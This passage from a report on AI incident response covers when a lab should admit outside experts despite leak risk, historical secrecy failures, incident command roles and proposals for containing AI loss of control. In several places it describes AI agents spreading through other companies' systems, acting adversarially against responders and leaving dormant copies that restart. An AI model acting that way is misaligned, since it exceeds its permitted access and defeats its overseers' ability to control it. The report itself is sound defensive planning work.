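| Yearly leak rate per person | Added risk of a leak | Gain needed if L is one fifth of H | Gain needed if L equals H | Gain needed if L is five times H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 points | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 5% | 7.1 points | 1.4 points | 7.1 points | 35.5 points |
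| 20% | 22.7 points | 4.5 points | 22.7 points | More than 100, so never |

Suppose the responder believes the specialists would add five percentage points to the chance of containment. At a leak rate of 5%, the lab should admit them if a leak would do less than about 70% of the harm of failure. At 1%, it should admit them unless a leak would be more than three times as bad as failure. At 20%, it should admit them only if a leak would do no more than slightly over a fifth of the harm of failure.

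If an agent is still spreading through other companies' systems, a failed response is probably much worse than a leak. A leak could be much worse if the agent has stopped and the file contains a method that thousands of people could copy. Forty extra readers are then hard to justify, but two or three might be enough.

The risk that newcomers add rises with p only up to a point. If the first twenty people are very likely to leak, the secret will probably come out anyway, and forty more make less difference. In this example, the newcomers add at most 38.5 points, at a leak rate of about 72% a year. So if a leak would do one fifth of the harm of failure, reducing the chance of failure by 7.7 points is enough to justify admitting them whatever the true value of p, provided the formula's other assumptions hold.

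The responder can also apply the rule to one person at a time. A twenty-first person adds 0.18 percentage points to the risk of a leak. If a leak would do a fifth of the harm of failure, that person is worth admitting if he or she has at least a one in 2,700 chance, roughly, of preventing failure. The first virologist to look at a problem involving viruses should easily meet that threshold, but the fifteenth might not, because the others will already have said most of what he or she knows. It is therefore better to list the questions the responders cannot answer and admit people to answer them than to choose a headcount.

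Estimates of g and L will be rough and easy to bias. A manager who includes lawsuits and embarrassment in L will keep out people the public would want included. Because the lab's own losses and the physical and technical harm are separate reasons for secrecy, it is better to calculate L from the harm first, then see whether adding the lab's losses changes the answer. L also falls over time, for example as customers repair a flaw. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose.

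### Risks outside the formula

The formula treats leaks as independent, but people often leak for a shared reason. Several members of a team may talk to reporters because they all think the lab is hiding a danger, or one misdirected email may expose the whole group. For a given average p, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak. But a leak that does happen may reveal more, and a single bad decision by the lab can raise everyone's p on the same day.

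The risk of theft depends more on how many systems store the file than on how many people read it. A thief has only one system to attack if forty experts all read the file on the same secure system, but forty if each expert takes a copy back to a different employer. A simple way to account for this is to add a second rate for each organisation that stores the material. If we assume, again for illustration, a 20% yearly chance of theft from each organisation, the total risk over 14 days rises from 10.9% to 13.6% when the experts come from four firms that all keep copies, and to 34% when they come from forty.

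Attackers do target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own, both involving outside attackers. In March, somebody stole a key that gave paid access to publicly available AI models. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, where a faulty app exposed it to the internet for several days. The thief used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. Nobody noticed for so long partly because METR's ordinary tests also use enormous amounts of computing, and partly because there was no bill or spending limit to alert anyone.

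The researcher had no access to confidential material, and METR found no sign that the thief took anything but the key. METR's security consultant, the firm Calif, checked the findings and did its own assessment.

In the May incident, attackers came closer to confidential information. After a tip-off, METR watched them probe its public systems and try to trick its staff into giving up their logins. They apparently wanted money and perhaps access to the most advanced AI models. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made an unpublished set of test results accessible. The set was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had also probed that part of the site, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any private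 data.

METR sorts its data into four categories. The misplaced outputs belonged to the third, which includes results from private models and reasoning that developers hide from ordinary users. The fourth and most sensitive category covers information such as training methods, release dates and labs' internal incidents. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing from either category.

This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with. Two incidents at one organisation are too few to give a theft rate, but they suggest that responders should ask where an evaluator will keep the material, as well as whether the evaluator is trustworthy. Separating confidential work from ordinary work limited the damage in March, but the separation failed in May because some of the data was in the wrong place, a mistake that choosing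 carefully whom to tell would not have prevented.

An attack on an evaluator can also interrupt the response. After the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what had happened. A lab relying on METR's computers in an emergency might have lost its investigators during that time.

The risk that outsiders will infer an incident depends on what they can see of the response. Forty specialists who cancel their teaching and fly to the same city may reveal more than forty who join remotely from their usual offices. Labs that regularly consult outside experts have an advantage, because another visit from a biologist would not seem unusual.

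Finally, the formula assumes that everyone gets the same access, though few responders need the whole file. Suppose five of the forty newcomers get everything and the other thirty-five get a version whose leak would do a tenth of the harm. With p still at 5%, admitting them adds the equivalent of about 1.6 percentage points of full-leak risk instead of 7.1. If a full leak would do a fifth of the harm of failure, raising the chance of success by about 0.3 points is enough to justify admitting them.

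### Lowering the risk per person

Halving p reduces the chance of a leak as much as halving N. In the example, either lowers the risk from 10.9% to 5.6%, but halving N means losing thirty people and what they know. To give all sixty access at the original 3.8% risk, the lab would have to lower p to about 1.7% a year. Nobody has measured how much any precaution lowers p, so the lab has to compare precautions by the kinds of leak each can stop.

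Reading rooms stop people from taking copies away. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that outside auditors of AI systems work in SCIFs, the secure rooms governments use for classified material. Auditors could work as they like inside but could not carry out paper or flash drives. The paper lists upkeep and inconvenience as the main drawbacks and expects the rooms to be worthwhile in universities and cities with many AI companies, though it leaves a detailed cost estimate to later work.

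A reading room is a good precaution for data hazards but a poor one for idea hazards. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, and few people could remember a long genetic sequence, but anyone can remember that a certain kind of attack works. A reading room can also exclude specialists who are abroad or need equipment from their own laboratories.

Lab-owned devices that stay on site give some of the same protection with less construction, and let the lab choose the software. They also remove most of the added risk of theft through other employers' networks, though the lab's own network is still a target and may be compromised in a control incident. OpenAI had Wijk and colleagues work on its premises. If the lab forbids all outside software, the experts may lose tools they need, so the lab should ask which tools those are and check them before the experts arrive.

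Logging records who opened which file and when. It can deter deliberate copying and shorten the search after a leak, but it does nothing about leaks through conversation. Someone must also be able to recognise unusual use, as the three-week theft from METR showed. METR has since logged more database queries, monitored for unusual use of its access keys, and worked to remove false alarms. For a response lasting days, a useful test of logging is whether someone would notice a strange download the same evening.

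Ending access early mainly limits theft, because a stolen password stops working and the specialist sees no later material. But a specialist whose login expires after two days still knows the secret on day 14, so he or she still counts towards N for leaks by talking. METR has also shortened the life of its credentials and narrowed their permissions. Both measures take little effort, provided someone can renew access quickly when a task overruns.

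Telling each person less reduces the harm of a leak, whether someone talks or the information is stolen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and says that limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from insiders. Vetting people and having them sign agreements also helps but cannot remove that risk, as shown by the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime US atomic bomb programme. Telling each person less has the usual drawback of compartmentalisation, which the other precautions mostly avoid.

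A lab in a hurry should start with narrow permissions and short-lived logins, which take little time to set up and rarely stop anyone from working. It should reserve the reading room for material that would be dangerous to copy, and split the file only where the tasks are separate. If the risk is still too high after that, the lab can remove people, starting with those whose questions someone else can answer.

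## What secret programmes lost by keeping specialists out

It is hard to estimate what a response would lose without a particular specialist, because a warning that nobody gave leaves no record. Official inquiries into failed secret operations are the best substitute for that record, since investigators could question the people inside and find out what outsiders had known at the time. An inquiry can fairly easily establish that a specialist was missing, but it is much harder to show that the specialist would have changed the result, and the investigators often doubted it.

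### Uranium at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoirs that compartmentalisation was "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plants separated the explosive form of uranium, U-235, from the common form, and most of the staff did not know why. Even people who handled the uranium, such as the chemist Bill Wilcox, referred to it only by a code name, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2005).

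In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls how secrecy nearly led to an explosion at Oak Ridge. The plant kept making mistakes in measuring how much U-235 its samples contained. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted on going to see why. The Army objected because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling along a tank of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified kind in the same way. They said they would, and hadn't considered that it might explode until he asked.

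Army officers had considered the danger and dismissed it, because they knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting U-235. In a solution, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium can start a reaction. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, even though the solution would not explode like a bomb. This was basic knowledge at Los Alamos, but nobody had passed it on to the people who needed it.

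Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two teams calculate how much uranium could safely accumulate. Feynman then toured the plant and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed the boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. The remedies were simply to keep the boxes apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

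The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman answered, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned the physics too. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. Feynman could teach them what they needed to know about neutrons without explaining how to build the bomb.

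Feynman thought the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention, but he said so decades later, in a funny story with himself as the hero. By his own account, Oak Ridge was then producing only tiny amounts of U-235. Pure material in quantities above 100 grams did not start reaching Los Alamos until late 1944, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021). So an accident was probably not imminent, and somebody else might have spotted the problem in time.

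The physics is not in doubt, however. In 1958 a uranium solution did start a chain reaction at Oak Ridge and irradiated eight workers. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan, who had little training in the danger, poured too much solution into a tank, and two of them died. Tokaimura in particular supports Feynman's view that people can't reliably follow safety rules they don't understand.

Oak Ridge also shows a weakness in admitting specialists only to answer questions that responders know they cannot answer. Nobody at the plant knew to ask about the danger Segrè found. He noticed it because he was there about something else and could look around. A lab can arrange this on purpose by asking a specialist to look over the whole response for an hour before assigning a narrower task.

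### Open discussion behind a fence

Oppenheimer, by contrast, let scientists at Los Alamos discuss one another's work, and he held a regular colloquium for them. Groves disliked this but tolerated it, partly because the site was remote and the Army controlled who came and went. Censors also read the mail. But Feynman found gaps in the security. Workmen used a hole in the fence as a short cut, and secret papers were kept in cabinets that anyone could empty from underneath.

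Even at Los Alamos, the openness did not extend to everyone. The Army had recruited young technicians to run the calculating machines but had not told them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work, and they completed nine in the next three months. They also began working at night without supervision and invented better methods.

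Feynman credits the explanation with all of this, but other changes probably helped. He had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anyone, and the team had learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, some of the new methods depended on knowing what the calculation was for, so better management alone could not have produced them.

The openness also exposed the project to spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

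Both men worked on the plutonium bomb themselves, so they would have known much of what they passed on even under strict compartments and without Oppenheimer's colloquium. Fuchs had already been spying in New York, where he worked on a method of separating uranium. George Koval, another Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge under Groves's rules, and his job checking for radiation took him into many of the buildings. Compartments would have reduced what the spies learned, but better vetting might have done more. British security files contained reports of Fuchs's communist past, and the Americans relied on the British to clear him.

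### The Iran hostage rescue

In April 1980 the US military tried to rescue the Americans whom Iranian militants were holding in Tehran. Eight helicopters left an aircraft carrier for Desert One, a refuelling point in the Iranian desert. The mission needed six to continue, but only five arrived in working order, so the commander called it off. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

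The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) gives the findings of six senior officers who had played no part in the mission and reviewed it under a retired admiral, James Holloway. The planners had considered asking a few experienced outsiders to criticise the plan as it developed, but decided against it to limit the number of people who knew, so they reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, had to judge the plan from oral briefings without their usual staff's help. As far as Holloway's group could discover, nobody issued a final written version of the plan.

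For the same reason, the units never rehearsed the whole mission together. A refuelling test used two transport planes and four helicopters, far fewer than the mission itself. During the mission, in the dark and noise, some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders or whether to obey.

Compartmentalisation also separated the pilots from the weather forecasters. The forecasters had a table of how often clouds of suspended dust formed along the route. But the pilots had little or no direct contact with them and got the forecasts through an intelligence officer. The pilots said nobody had told them about the dust, and they flew into two clouds of it. One pilot, whose instruments were failing, turned back about 25 minutes from clear air. His would have been the mission's sixth working helicopter, and he later said he would probably have gone on if he had known how close the clear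 air was. The crew of the leading transport plane knew, but everyone was keeping radio silence.

This is the closest link between secrecy and failure in any of these inquiries, but it is incomplete. The helicopters were up to 85 minutes late, so even with six the force might not have had enough darkness left, and it still had to assault the embassy. Holloway's group thought direct contact between forecasters and pilots was unlikely to have changed the outcome that night, and concluded that no single action had caused the failure.

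Some of the trouble had little to do with secrecy. The crew of the first helicopter to drop out followed normal procedure after a warning light suggested a cracked rotor blade. They did not know that engineers had found no such crack in the 210 blades they had inspected from that model. But security was the only reason the group could find for launching eight helicopters instead of eleven, and the extra three might have helped more than any specialist.

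Holloway's group did not think secrecy was a mistake. It believed success depended entirely on surprise, and it noted that the secret held, even though people only loosely involved in the preparations had worked out what was coming. It wanted "slightly greater selectivity", meaning a few carefully chosen reviewers and perhaps three or four more people to coordinate training.

Others criticised the secrecy more harshly. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes a senior official wondering whether too much secrecy could have wrecked the operation. He thought it lucky that somebody had tipped off the NSA, because its orders came at the last minute and it would not otherwise have known what to listen for. *Operation Eagle Claw*, a later study by an Air Force officer, Radvanyi, blames excessive secrecy for many of the mission's problems.

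Holloway's main recommendation was a permanent task force and a standing panel of advisers, so that the next commander would not have to build an organisation from nothing. The Department of Defense's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) traces the military's later creation of a special operations command to the failed rescue. A lab could achieve the same purpose by choosing two or three outside reviewers in advance.

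### One lawyer for a surveillance programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to intercept some international communications without a court order. He personally decided who could know about the programme besides the people running it. The inspectors general of five agencies later examined the results in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

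The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed 80 to 90 people on the programme at the start. But in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law permits, only John Yoo knew about it. His superior did not, so the office could not carry out its usual peer review. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the programme on the day he learned of it. He asked to bring in his deputy and chief of staff, without success.

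Yoo argued that the law on surveillance did not bind the president in wartime. He left out a section that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war, a provision suggesting that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also did not discuss a leading Supreme Court case on the president's wartime powers, and he described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

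Yoo left in May 2003. His successor, Patrick Philbin, was raising concerns by August, and Jack Goldsmith, the office's new head, soon shared them. In March 2004, two White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, and he refused. Several officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign before Bush agreed to change the programme. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

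This comes close to a before-and-after test, because new readers found serious errors within months. But the department had also replaced one lawyer with others, and a second lawyer who shared Yoo's views might have approved his work. The White House may have kept the circle small because it wanted the answer Yoo gave. In that case, secrecy was a way to avoid criticism, and adding another friendly lawyer would have changed nothing. The inspectors general couldn't resolve this, partly because Yoo, Ashcroft and three other senior officials did not give interviews.

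The programme also kept out people who needed to use the information it produced. CIA officials told investigators that too many senior managers knew about the programme and too few of the analysts who could have worked with the information. The analysts who did know got no formal training beyond an initial briefing. FBI agents complained that leads lacked detail. The Justice Department had known since 2002 that the programme might affect what prosecutors must disclose to defendants, but it told no terrorism prosecutors until mid-2004.

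It is less clear how much intelligence the agencies lost as a result. Hayden considered the programme extremely valuable, while many of its users called it one tool among several. Some analysts had better sources and might have ignored the material anyway. Because the NSA hid where its reports came from, even people who had used them often couldn't say whether the programme had helped. The programme stayed secret for four years, until *The New York Times* exposed part of it in December 2005.

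### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,500 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, hoping to set off an uprising against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA's internal review, *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), listed four extremely serious planning mistakes. One was the failure to get a "cold and objective appraisal" from the agency's best people, especially those not involved in the operation.

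*The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) describes two intelligence units in the branch that ran the operation. The invasion planners had their own unit, whose analysts became so absorbed in the plan that their judgement suffered. The branch's regular intelligence section could not check their work because it did not know the invasion plans and could not see all the sources.

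Even Robert Amory, who led the CIA's analysts, was never officially told of the operation, according to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser. Schlesinger called the effect of need-to-know "idiotic", since reporters already knew something was going on.

The excluded people could have questioned the plan using existing intelligence. Recent studies had put Castro's army at 32,000 and his militia at 200,000, and Kirkpatrick thought they gave "clear warning" that the planners should reconsider. No organised resistance was waiting to join the brigade. The planners could read all this, but they were exhausted and under pressure to act before the rainy season and before their volunteers got out of hand. The Joint Chiefs received the final plan only orally and could not have their staff study it.

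Secrecy kept doing harm when there was little left to protect. For more than three months, American newspapers had been reporting on the preparations. The CIA still used obsolete bombers so that it could deny involvement, and held back modern rifles and a type of surgical tent that might be traced to the United States. A responder should therefore check from time to time whether a secret is still secret, because the restrictions may outlast the reason for them.

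Tracy Barnes, a senior officer in the directorate that ran the invasion, wrote a rebuttal of Kirkpatrick's findings. He blamed the defeat on President John F. Kennedy's cancellation of an air strike, which left Castro with jets that destroyed the brigade's ammunition at sea. Jack Pfeiffer later attacked the findings too, in a draft history that the CIA never finished. Kirkpatrick may also have had a motive for criticising the directorate, since he was rumoured to want its head's job. But General Maxwell Taylor, who led the president's own inquiry, agreed with Kirkpatrick that the brigade was too small to hold its beachhead for much longer, even with control of the air.

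Warner takes a third explanation from the historian Piero Gleijeses. The White House believed that the exiles could escape into the countryside as guerrillas if the landing failed. CIA officials said they believed this too, but tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send in US troops. Both groups knew about the secret plan, so this misunderstanding was a coordination failure that an extra analyst might not have prevented. An independent review would probably not have made the invasion succeed, but it might have persuaded somebody to cancel it.

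### A small group that included the right person

Eighteen months later, Kennedy again had to make decisions about Cuba in secret. After spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there in October 1962, he kept the discovery from the public for six days while little more than a dozen advisers argued over what to do. One of them was Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, personally.

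On 27 October, Kennedy had two letters from Khrushchev to answer. In the first, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In the second, he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy thought he would have to agree. Thompson told Kennedy directly that he was wrong. Thompson thought Khrushchev might settle for being able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. Kennedy replied on the first letter's terms, and Khrushchev accepted the next day.

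Thompson's advice fits what happened, but Kennedy also had his brother Robert secretly promise the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, so nobody can say how much difference the advice made. The missiles in Cuba were public knowledge by then, although the group's discussions were still private. The first week's secret was not especially safe either, because reporters had pieced together much of it by the weekend and Kennedy had to ask their newspapers to delay publishing.

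Still, the comparison with the Bay of Pigs is useful because the president and many of his advisers were the same. A group of a dozen can include someone who knows the adversary and keep a secret for a week, but that person has to be willing to contradict the leader.

### Wider sharing and the Manning disclosures

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks, found that agencies had failed to share what they knew. By March 2000, for example, the CIA had learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a future hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. In its 2004 report, the commission urged the government to replace a culture of "need-to-know" with one of "need-to-share".

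Agencies widened access over the next few years, and the State Department put a large collection of its diplomatic cables on a secret military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports.

The sharing reforms were only partly responsible for the leak. They help explain how Manning, an analyst in Iraq, could read cables from embassies worldwide. But the military reports from Iraq were close to Manning's own work, so even a strict need-to-know rule might have allowed access to many of them. The Army also let analysts copy files onto discs and did not notice the enormous downloads. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, judged the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest", though other officials feared for people named in the documents.

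The cables were open to people who didn't need them for their work, including the person who leaked them. If half a million people could open the collection, the leak formula predicts about two leaks a year even at the lowest rate Grimes calculated. By contrast, telling the FBI about one suspect would have taken a single message to a few people. After the disclosures, the State Department withdrew its cables from the military network, so analysts who needed them lost access.

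### Who was missing

The people missing from these programmes had similar jobs. Oak Ridge lacked a safety specialist who understood the hazard but had no part in production. The Iran rescue, the Bay of Pigs and Yoo's legal opinions lacked independent reviewers. The surveillance programme also left out many of the people who had to use what it produced, much as the pilots had to rely on forecasters they never met.

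Need-to-know tends to exclude critics, safety specialists and users even when everyone applies it honestly. Managers ask who is needed to carry out the plan, and the plan has no step for a critic or a safety specialist. Users are involved only at the end, so telling them can always wait. Senior people get access because of their rank. The total number of people with access doesn't reveal the problem. Dozens of people knew about the surveillance programme, but only one of them was a lawyer in the office that had to judge it.

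A lab can correct for this by filling three roles on the first day: someone who knows the physical or technical hazard, a reviewer who did not help write the containment plan and can read all of it, and someone from the group that will have to act on the result, such as an engineer at an affected company. On the earlier assumptions of a 5% yearly leak rate and a 14-day secret, adding three people to a team of twenty raises the risk of a leak by about half a percentage point. The reviewer should report to somebody other than the head of the response, who might otherwise choose a reviewer likely to agree with them.

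### How far the comparison goes

Most of these cases are failures, because governments rarely hold inquiries into secret operations that go well. If many successful operations also left out reviewers and specialists, leaving them out explains less of the failures than it seems to. The Manhattan Project was heavily compartmentalised and produced a bomb in about three years.

By contrast, the better-known US raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan in 2011 was reviewed and rehearsed without the secret getting out, and it succeeded. Officials brought in a few fresh analysts to challenge the evidence that he was there, and the troops practised on a replica. One helicopter crashed during the raid, reportedly in part because the replica had wire fences where the real compound had solid walls, which changed the airflow. But the planners had backup helicopters, and the mission continued. One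 raid proves little, but it does show that strict secrecy can leave room for both.

Military planners also had more reason to value surprise, because Iranian guards or Castro's army would have changed their plans if they had learned what was coming. A lab can repair a software flaw even if everyone knows the repair is under way, which argues for admitting more people than a military planner would. But a criminal might use a leaked exploit the same afternoon, while the Soviet Union needed years and an enormous industry to use what Fuchs gave it.

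Time may be the biggest difference. The rescue planners had over five months and the invasion planners more than a year, so they could have found a reviewer without delaying either operation. A lab trying to stop an active agent may have an hour. In that case, it should act first and have the reviewer start with what the team plans to do next.

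## Organising the response so that outsiders can join

A specialist who arrives during an emergency needs to know whom to report to, what to work on and who can answer questions. American firefighters developed a system for this in the 1970s, and most of it suits an AI lab.

### The incident command system

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed about 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. The crews came from federal, state and local agencies with different radio frequencies, different words for the same equipment and separate chains of command. Congress then funded a research programme in which the US Forest Service and California's fire agencies developed the incident command system, a standard structure of roles that lets several organisations respond to one emergency under a single plan. Federal agencies have had to use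 it since the early 2000s.

An incident commander sets the objectives. The commander may do everything on a small incident, but hands work to four sections as the incident grows. Operations fights the fire. Planning gathers information, keeps track of who is there and writes the next plan. Logistics supplies equipment and communications, and finance and administration handles contracts and costs. Three officers also report directly to the commander. The liaison officer deals with other organisations, the safety officer looks for dangers and can stop unsafe work immediately, and the public information officer speaks to the press.

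Each supervisor should have three to seven people, ideally about five. Without such a limit, a lab that invites many experts may leave most of them with nobody who has time to talk to them. If the forty specialists in the earlier leak calculation chose leaders from among themselves, they would need at least five groups, each with a leader and seven others.

When several organisations share responsibility, they can form a unified command. They set joint objectives and appoint one head of operations, but each keeps its own authority. This would suit a lab and a company whose systems the lab's agents have entered, because neither can switch off the other's machines. They could agree to stop the agents, preserve the logs and look for other victims.

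### Where an outside expert fits

An organisation that offers help deals with the liaison officer. An individual expert usually joins the planning section as a technical specialist, and the planning chief can lend the specialist to operations for a few hours without reassigning anyone else.

The planning section also keeps the record of the incident, so its chief is well placed to decide what each specialist sees. The public information officer controls what goes to the press, with the commander's approval. The system allows for a separate intelligence and investigations function to handle police or intelligence material, and a lab could set up a similar function for the most dangerous part of its file.

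For each work period, typically 12 or 24 hours, the planning section writes an incident action plan. It contains the objectives, a chart of who reports to whom, and a sheet for each team with its task, leader and contacts. Fire crews can usually see the whole plan, but a lab can give each team only its own sheet and restrict the full plan to the commander, the section chiefs, the safety officer and the independent reviewer.

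Suppose again that an agent has ordered genetic material. A virologist's sheet might read: "By 18:00, decide whether any of these four sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus. Ask the planning chief for anything else you need, and report any other danger you notice." The virologist doesn't have to know which model placed the orders or how it got into the account. The last instruction is there because Segrè, at Oak Ridge, found a hazard that nobody had asked him to look for.

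### The roles at an AI lab

The table suggests who could fill each role at a lab, and who should have the power to order a shutdown or admit an expert. It adds the engineer on duty and the independent reviewer to the roles in the fire service's chart. A small lab will have to combine some of the other roles.

| Role | Who could hold it | Main job | May order a shutdown? | May admit an outside expert? |
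|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Whoever receives the alert | Starts the response | Yes, for the activity that set off the alert | No |
| Incident commander | A senior security or safety manager, chosen in advance | Sets objectives and approves each plan | Yes, for anything the lab runs, and only the commander may approve a restart | Yes, and settles disputes |
| Safety officer | Someone who knows the hazard | Looks for harm from the agent or from the response itself | Yes, temporarily, without asking | Can request one |
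| Operations chief | Head of security engineering | Contains the agent and cancels logins | Yes, for affected systems | No |
| Planning chief | An experienced investigator | Keeps the file, writes the plan and supervises specialists | No | Yes, within limits the commander sets |
| Logistics chief | Head of IT | Provides clean devices, accounts and rooms | No | No, but opens and closes their access |
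| Finance and administration chief | A contracts manager | Prepares agreements and tracks costs | No | No |
| Liaison officer | Someone who already knows people at other labs and agencies | Deals with affected companies and governments | No | No, but passes on offers of help |
| Public information officer | Head of communications | Prepares public statements | No | No |
| Independent reviewer | Someone who did not write the plan | Reads and criticises the whole plan | No, but can ask the safety officer | Can recommend one |

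Several people can stop a system but only one can restart it, because an unnecessary pause in a test usually does little harm. Stopping a product that customers depend on can do much more. Amazon Web Services (2026) told a workshop held by NIST that its customers improvise containment during an incident, and that the shutdown can do more damage than the attacker. For example, killing an agent may corrupt the systems that use its output. The company recommends working out the options for each component beforehand, with the business cost of each and the name of whoever can accept that cost. A lab could use such a list to mark which systems the engineer on duty may stop alone and which require a call to the commander.

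Only two people can admit experts, so that the list of who knows what stays accurate. Both need deputies, because otherwise an expert might have to wait overnight for approval. *Incident Response Team Roles*, by the software vendor IR-OS, also recommends a scribe and a legal liaison, which make sense for a company that expects lawsuits.

### Proposals for AI emergencies

Writers on AI emergencies have mostly focused on when to act and what to switch off. Writing for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

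Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for catastrophes, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Where regaining control is still possible, he distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, many agents might interact too fast for people to supervise, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. An adversarial system works against the response, so he recommends escalating deliberately through three classes of measures. The mildest includes isolating particular systems, and the most severe includes shutting down power grids. He also says responders must eliminate the threat before lifting any containment, because dormant copies could start up again.

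This scheme depends on what the AI system is trying to do, which responders may not know. OpenAI and its outside investigators were still trying to work out the July agents' motives weeks after the intrusion. A lab should therefore trigger the circuit-breaker first and assume an adversary until the evidence suggests otherwise. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, where outside experts may be most useful.

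China is fitting AI into its existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases, which are set by law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four severity levels.

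Chinese officials have used the same phases for natural disasters and public health emergencies, so they don't have to learn a new system during a crisis. But Zhang and colleagues think much of the technical detail is still missing, and that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their proposal that developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities belongs to the first two phases.

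These proposals are compatible with incident command. A lab could use severity levels to decide when to appoint a commander, use circuit-breakers to gain time, and then use the roles in the table to decide who does what.

### How well the system works

The management researchers Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a large California fire department and found its commanders more flexible than the organisation chart suggests. They added and removed roles as a fire changed, and people switched jobs. The right to make a decision could also pass to whoever knew most about the problem, even someone junior, without changing the formal ranks. A lab should want the same when a visiting biologist knows more than the commander. But these firefighters knew whose judgement to trust because they had trained together and shared a great deal of experience.

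Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) were more sceptical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. They looked at search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters and called the system a partial solution. It worked best when responders belonged to an existing community and the tasks were routine for them, and less well when new groups formed during the disaster and joined in.

The response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 supports this. The 9/11 Commission attributed its success to the incident command system, a regional approach, and the trust that local and federal responders had already built. The Commission added that the attack in New York was a much harder problem, so comparing the two sites can't isolate the effect of the command structure. Jensen and Thompson (2016), who reviewed the literature on incident command in the journal *Disasters*, found surprisingly little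 research for such a widely used system. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, because researchers can't randomly assign command structures to disasters.

A serious AI incident would probably be close to the worst case for incident command, because the problem would be unfamiliar and the responders would never have met. The best remedy is for labs to practise with likely outsiders before an incident. Even in a two-hour exercise, an evaluator would learn whom to call and the lab would find out whether the evaluator's login works.

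### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's Macondo well, a mile under the Gulf of Mexico, for 87 days. A Coast Guard admiral gave final approval under a unified command, but BP designed and carried out the work on the well. A lab would be in a similar position after a control incident, because it would have caused the problem and have most of the knowledge needed to solve it.

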